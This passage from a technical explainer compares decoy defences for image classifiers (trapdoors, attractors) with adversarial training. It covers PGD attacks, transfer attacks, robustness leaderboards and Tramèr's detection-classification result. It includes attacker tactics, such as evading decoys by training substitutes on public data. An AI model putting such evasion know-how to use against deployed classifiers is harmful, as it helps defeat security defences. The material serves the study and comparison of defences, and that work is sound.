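A stronger attack might also find undetected images that don't resemble the target. The second part of each step in Qin and colleagues' attack tries to improve the results on all three checks at once, even those the image already passes. Bryniarski and colleagues later showed that wasting effort this way can make a weak detector look strong. An attack that tried to improve only the results on checks the image still failed would have more of the permitted change left to preserve the image's original appearance.

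## Decoys compared with patching the weak regions

A decoy leaves a classifier's natural weak regions in place, while adversarial training, the main form of patching, tries to shrink them. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) considers adversarial training the only empirical defence that has survived years of attacks. It takes much longer than training a decoy and usually makes the classifier less accurate on clean images. But its protection doesn't depend on a secret, so an attacker gains little by learning how it works.

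### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as two nested problems:

minimise over the weights: average of [ maximum of loss(F(x + δ), y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that most raises the loss on each training image x with correct label y. In the outer problem, the defender adjusts the weights to make that highest loss as low as possible. Researchers call this a min-max problem. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program runs a few steps of PGD and trains on the resulting input.

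The program has to repeat this search throughout training. In the four-pixel "stop" and "yield" classifier, for example, a total above zero still means "yield", and the attacker can move each pixel by 0.05. The table adds two invented sets of weights that further training might produce.

| Weights | Clean stop sign | First adversarial input | Worst permitted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 2, −3, 1, −4 | −0.40 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
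| After retraining on the first adversarial input: 2, −3, −2, 2 | −0.40 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| After adversarial training: 1, −1, 0, −2 | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

In the second row, the owner has added the known adversarial input to the training data, labelled it "stop" and retrained once, and the model now gets that input right. But an attacker who runs the search again will darken the third pixel and brighten the fourth, the reverse of the first attack, and the model will answer "yield" again. In the third row, the sizes of the weights add up to 4 instead of 10, so no permitted change can move the total by more than 0.2, and the model still answers "stop".

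Retraining a model on known failures corrects its errors on those inputs and perhaps on some similar ones. Adversarial training looks for new failures in the current model at every update. Shan and colleagues describe adversarial training as making a model less sensitive to specific known attacks, but that description fits one-off retraining better. They are right that adversarial training protects only against input changes up to the chosen ε.

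The repeated search makes training much slower. Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does each weight update. With ten PGD steps, each batch of images therefore needs about eleven pairs of passes, compared with one in ordinary training. A training run that ordinarily takes ten hours would take about 110. Based on Shan and colleagues' figures, it would take at most 15 hours with trapdoors.

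Single-step searches need much less computation but can fail badly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports such a failure on CIFAR-100. At the smallest size of change tested, accuracy under attack was 23.8% for a network trained with ten-step PGD and 22.7% for one trained with N-FGSM, a single-step method. At the largest size, accuracy fell to 4.1% for the first network and 0% for the second. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the single-step attack used in training but has no resistance to attacks that take several steps.

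### The current record

Shan and colleagues proposed decoys partly because they thought it might be impossible in practice to stop attackers from computing adversarial inputs. Adversarial training has since made slow progress on that problem.

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced the leaderboard that researchers use to compare patched models. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. One of them, Square, uses random search instead of the gradient, so a model can't score well just by masking its gradient. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still labels correctly under attack. In the best-known test, on CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 and succeeds if the model gives any wrong label.

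A very large network, WideResNet-94-16, ranks first on CIFAR-10, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a separate list that omits this network, gives robust accuracies of 66.1% for a 2021 model and 71.1% for a 2023 model. The record is therefore above 71%, while PGD reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to about 0%. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the leaderboard all date from 2018 to 2024, which suggests that progress has slowed or that researchers have moved on to other tests.

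ImageNet photographs are harder to classify robustly. Tramèr reported robust accuracy of 55% at an ε of 1/255 and 30% at 5/255 for classifiers released in 2019. Newer models probably do better, since *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger ImageNet models are generally more robust.

Patching makes most models less accurate on clean images, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) treats as a common trade-off. The loss is hard to measure because, as *VanillaBench* points out, comparing patched models with the best ordinary classifiers mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in network design.

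Protection also weakens as the permitted change grows. In the 2025 tests of N-FGSM, a small network trained with ten-step PGD correctly labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack at the smallest permitted change and 11% at the largest.

More data and larger models improve robustness, but only up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data* summarises experiments in which researchers trained WideResNets on large sets of synthetic images. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the size of both the model and the dataset, but levelled off near 90%, partly because a change of 8/255 per colour value can sometimes make a small image look like something else to people too. Giving such an image a new label shouldn't count as an error, so 100% robust accuracy isn't a sensible goal.

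Even so, a record above 71% compares well with the trapdoor detector's. Bryniarski and colleagues evaded that detector every time, with changes less than a third as large.

### Attacks computed on another model

An attacker can avoid a decoy by computing the attack on a model that doesn't have one. If the protected model still has its natural weak regions, some of these transfer attacks should work.

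Shan and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knows the trapdoor's exact pattern. The attacker retrains a copy of the model until the pattern no longer has any effect, which they call unlearning. This cut the trapdoor's success rate from 99% to about 2%. Attacks computed on the cleaned copy no longer led to the trapdoor, and on traffic signs the detector caught only 7.4% of them. But at most 6.7% of the attacks reached their target label on the original model, compared with at most 3% of attacks from a model that had never contained a trapdoor. Shan and colleagues conclude that removing the trapdoor can't help an attacker, however well it is done.

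Zhang and colleagues got very different results with attractors. Their attacker trained a substitute on CINIC-10, a public photo dataset with the same ten labels as CIFAR-10. The substitute had the same design as the target model, but the attacker didn't need the target's training images or outputs. The table shows the share of transfer attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Goal | Undefended model | Obfuscated model with attractors |
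|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Any wrong label | 76.1% | 73.3% |
| Momentum FGSM | Any wrong label | 75.7% | 73.9% |
| DeepFool | Any wrong label | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Momentum FGSM | One chosen label | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| ElasticNet | One chosen label | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The attractors made almost no difference. On MNIST, DeepFool even transferred better to the model with attractors (46.6%) than to the undefended one (37.6%).

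Most of the gap between the two papers probably comes from the attacker's goal, since Shan and colleagues ran only targeted attacks, which rarely transfer anyway. A targeted attack counts as a failure if it produces any label other than the target, even a wrong one. If an attacker wants a stop sign labelled "20 km/h limit" and the model labels it "yield", the attack has failed by this measure, although the car may still not stop.

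An attacker who would accept any wrong label can also target each one in turn. With ten labels there are nine wrong ones, and if each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 24% of the time. Real attempts on the same image are not independent, but the untargeted success rate can still be much higher than the targeted one.

The size of the change matters too. Four of Shan and colleagues' six attacks could change a colour value by at most 8 out of 255, while Zhang and colleagues' FGSM could change it by up to 25.5. Noise that strong may confuse a classifier without hitting a weak region the two models share, so part of the 76.1% may not be transfer in the usual sense.

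Shan and colleagues' other two attacks, CW and ElasticNet, have no such limit, but they look for the smallest change that works on the attacker's own model. Such a change barely crosses the boundary between two labels, so it may fail on a second model, whose boundary is likely to be in a slightly different place. DeepFool also stops just past the boundary, which would explain why it transferred much less often than FGSM.

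None of this proves that trapdoors leave the old weak regions open, because trapdoored models may differ from models with attractors in this respect. Testing this would require computing untargeted attacks on one clean model and trying them on both a trapdoored model and a second clean model. Shan and colleagues didn't report such a comparison.

The attacker's substitute model inherits the trapdoor if it is trained on the protected model's answers, as Shan and colleagues' traffic-sign test showed, but not if it is trained on independently labelled images. An attacker who suspects a decoy should therefore use public data where possible and not query the protected model at all.

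### The one direct comparison

Zhang and colleagues also compared attractors with adversarial training in their test where the attacker sees the recovered label. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender.

| Attack | MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, attractors | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, attractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 35.0% | 0.5% | 22.2% | 4.9% |
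| PGD | 90.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 6.3% |
| SPSA | 89.0% | 0.4% | 87.5% | 9.8% |
| Universal perturbation | 1.5% | 14.1% | 73.8% | 28.1% |
| CW | 48.0% | 2.8% | 100% | 10.4% |

Attractors look far better here, but the comparison has several problems. One is that it allowed changes of up to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1 (25.5/255). The settings came from DEEPSEC, and Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis*, objects that this is three times the usual size. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was meant to resist changes below 0.031. Even at 13/255, about half of what Zhang and colleagues allowed, the best robust accuracy that Tramèr could find was 44%.

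Perturbation size can't explain the MNIST results, though. The limit there was 0.3, and Tramèr cites an adversarially trained MNIST classifier that kept 94% accuracy at 0.25. Zhang and colleagues' version failed against PGD on 90.3% of images, so it must have been a poor example of adversarial training.

They don't describe how they trained the adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-10 it resisted most single-step FGSM attacks but no PGD attacks, as one would expect after training with a single-step search. They also cite Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM paper as their source for adversarial training. If they took the model from DEEPSEC, as they did their undefended classifiers, it may have had other faults. Carlini found three errors in the platform's PGD training: it mixed in clean images, used too small a network, and stopped after 20 passes through the data when the method needs 83. Possibly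 as a result, DEEPSEC ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above the PGD version.

The two defences also faced different tests. The adversarially trained model has no hidden parts, so the attacks on it targeted its real weakness, but the attacks on the attractor model didn't try to separate the classifier from the decoder. CW also has no fixed limit on how much it changes an input, so its 100% success rate against adversarial training doesn't show whether the changes were small enough to go unnoticed.

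This leaves a narrow result. Attractors did better than a weak form of adversarial training against attackers who didn't know how the attractors worked.

### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr proved that, if one ignores the amount of computation, detecting that something is wrong with an input isn't much easier than recovering its correct label. Given a detector that is robust against changes of size ε, one can build a classifier that is robust against changes of size ε/2.

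A detector is robust for a given clean image if it accepts the image with the right label and, for every input within ε of the image, either gives the right label or rejects the input. Suppose this holds up to ε = 8 brightness levels, and an attacker has changed an image by at most 4. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the changed image. If the detector accepts it, the classifier returns the detector's label.
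2. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all inputs within 4 levels of the changed image until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label.

The first step gives the right label because the changed image is within 8 levels of the clean one. The search in the second step always finds an image, since the clean image is within 4 levels of the changed one and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the clean image, so its label must be right too. The same principle applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

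This classifier would be impossible to run in practice because the search could involve about 10²⁹³¹ inputs for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values with nine possible settings each. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than a lack of computing power, limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but it does far worse on new ones. A claim of robust detection at 8/255 should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim for classification at 4/255.

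Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε, though this again requires an impractical search. The detector rejects any input for which the classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2. This includes many clean images, so the detector's clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

Tramèr used the first result to check 14 published detectors. For those that gave only detection rates, he estimated the robust accuracy they were claiming as at least:

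1 − clean error − false positive rate − share of attacks missed

He then compared it with the best robust classifier at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed. For example, the claimed figure for one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, but the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that did not take the detector into account, and other researchers later broke many of them.

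### Applying the check to decoys

The 14 did not include trapdoors or attractors, but their published results allow the same calculation. On CIFAR-10, the model with a trapdoor for every label misclassified 13.1% of clean images. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector missed 2.7% of FGSM attacks, its highest miss rate among the four attacks limited to 8/255. That gives 100 − 13.1 − 5 − 2.7 = 79.2%. The best classifier at 4/255 in Tramèr's comparison also scored about 79%.

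The trapdoor results didn't look suspicious by this measure, yet Carlini reduced the detection rate to zero. The check can catch implausibly strong claims but can miss more modest ones that are also false.

Attractors had a clean error of 10.0% and a false positive rate of 5%, and the most successful attack limited to 25.5/255 worked 10.4% of the time. Subtracting these from 100% gives a robust accuracy of 74.6%, far above the 44% that the best classifier reached at about half that distance. When Zhang and colleagues smoothed the gradient, their attack reduced robust accuracy to about 65% for the stitched model and 42% for the obfuscated one, assuming that they kept the same limit. The stitched model's result is still implausibly high, so a stronger attack on it probably exists.

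The check is arguably too strict for decoys, because robust detection has to cover every input within ε, while a decoy needs to catch only the inputs that attackers find. Tramèr's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a decoy that catches nearly all of today's attacks. But it makes a simple decoy unlikely to keep catching attacks once attackers change their search, because that would require something close to robust detection.

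### Combining decoys with adversarial training

Since attractors barely affect transfer attacks, Zhang and colleagues added an adversarially trained classifier to the detector. Both models label each input, and the system raises an alarm if they disagree, so a transfer attack succeeds only if it makes both give the same wrong label. Adding the classifier cut the transfer success rate on CIFAR-10 from 73.3% to 12.6% for FGSM, from 59.0% to 13.2% for PGD, and from 14.8% to 2.4% for targeted momentum FGSM.

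The pair's robustness may come entirely from the adversarially trained classifier. An attack that doesn't fool this classifier can't fool the pair, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the attacks fooled it on its own. The same check might work just as well with an ordinary model in place of the one with attractors.

They also expect few false alarms, because both models are accurate on clean images, but they report no measured rate. The obfuscated model was right on 89.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images. If the adversarially trained model were right on 80%, the two would disagree on at least 9.1% of clean images, nearly twice the 5% rate that was already impractical for a busy service.

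The attacker in this test computed everything on an ordinary substitute model. An attacker who knew about the second classifier could train two substitutes, one of them adversarially, and look for a change that makes both give the same wrong label. That would be harder than fooling either alone, but how much harder is unknown.

Another way to combine the two ideas is to add dummy classes during adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training requires the model to give a clean stop sign and an adversarial one the same label, which may partly explain why clean accuracy falls. With dummy classes, each label gets a twin, and the model can put the adversarial sign under "dummy stop". When the model is in use, the program converts "dummy stop" back to "stop".

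Like a decoy, a dummy class gives adversarial inputs a separate category, and the owner could log every dummy answer as a possible attack. It differs from a decoy because reaching it doesn't help the attacker, who still gets the label "stop". An attacker who knows about the conversion will aim for "yield" or "dummy yield" instead, and only the adversarial training defends against this. Extra labels alone don't protect a classifier, as Carlini and Wagner showed by defeating Grosse and colleagues' detector.

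### Choosing between them

The strongest argument for a decoy is that it can reveal an attack. If a patched classifier labels a doctored stop sign correctly, its owner gets no hint that anyone tampered with the sign. A decoy's alarm alerts the owner to a possible attack and shows which label the attacker would want, although most alarms will be false if attacks are rare.

An owner who mainly needs correct answers has more reason to choose adversarial training, since it is tested against attackers with full access to the model. A decoy may be a useful addition for an owner who wants to learn about attackers and can check the alarms, as long as the system's safety doesn't depend on the decoy.

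| | Adversarial training | Trapdoors | Attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | About 11 times ordinary training, with ten attack steps | At most 1.5 times ordinary training | None for the stitched model; the obfuscated one needs new training |
| Clean accuracy | Usually lower | 0.4 to 1.0 points lower, plus false alarms | 0.1 to 0.4 points lower when stitched, plus false alarms |
| Need for secrecy | None | The signature, which attackers can estimate from the weights | The messages and the boundary between classifier and decoder |
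| Guarantee | No proof; good test results up to the chosen ε | No proof that attacks will reach the trapdoor | Gradients point towards attractors, but a search may still end elsewhere |
| Information about attackers | None without a separate detector | An alarm and the label the attacker wants | An alarm and sometimes the original label |
| When attackers know the defence | Robust accuracy stays about the same | Detection falls to zero for the basic version | Attackers can remove the decoder from the stitched model; nobody has tested the obfuscated one fully |
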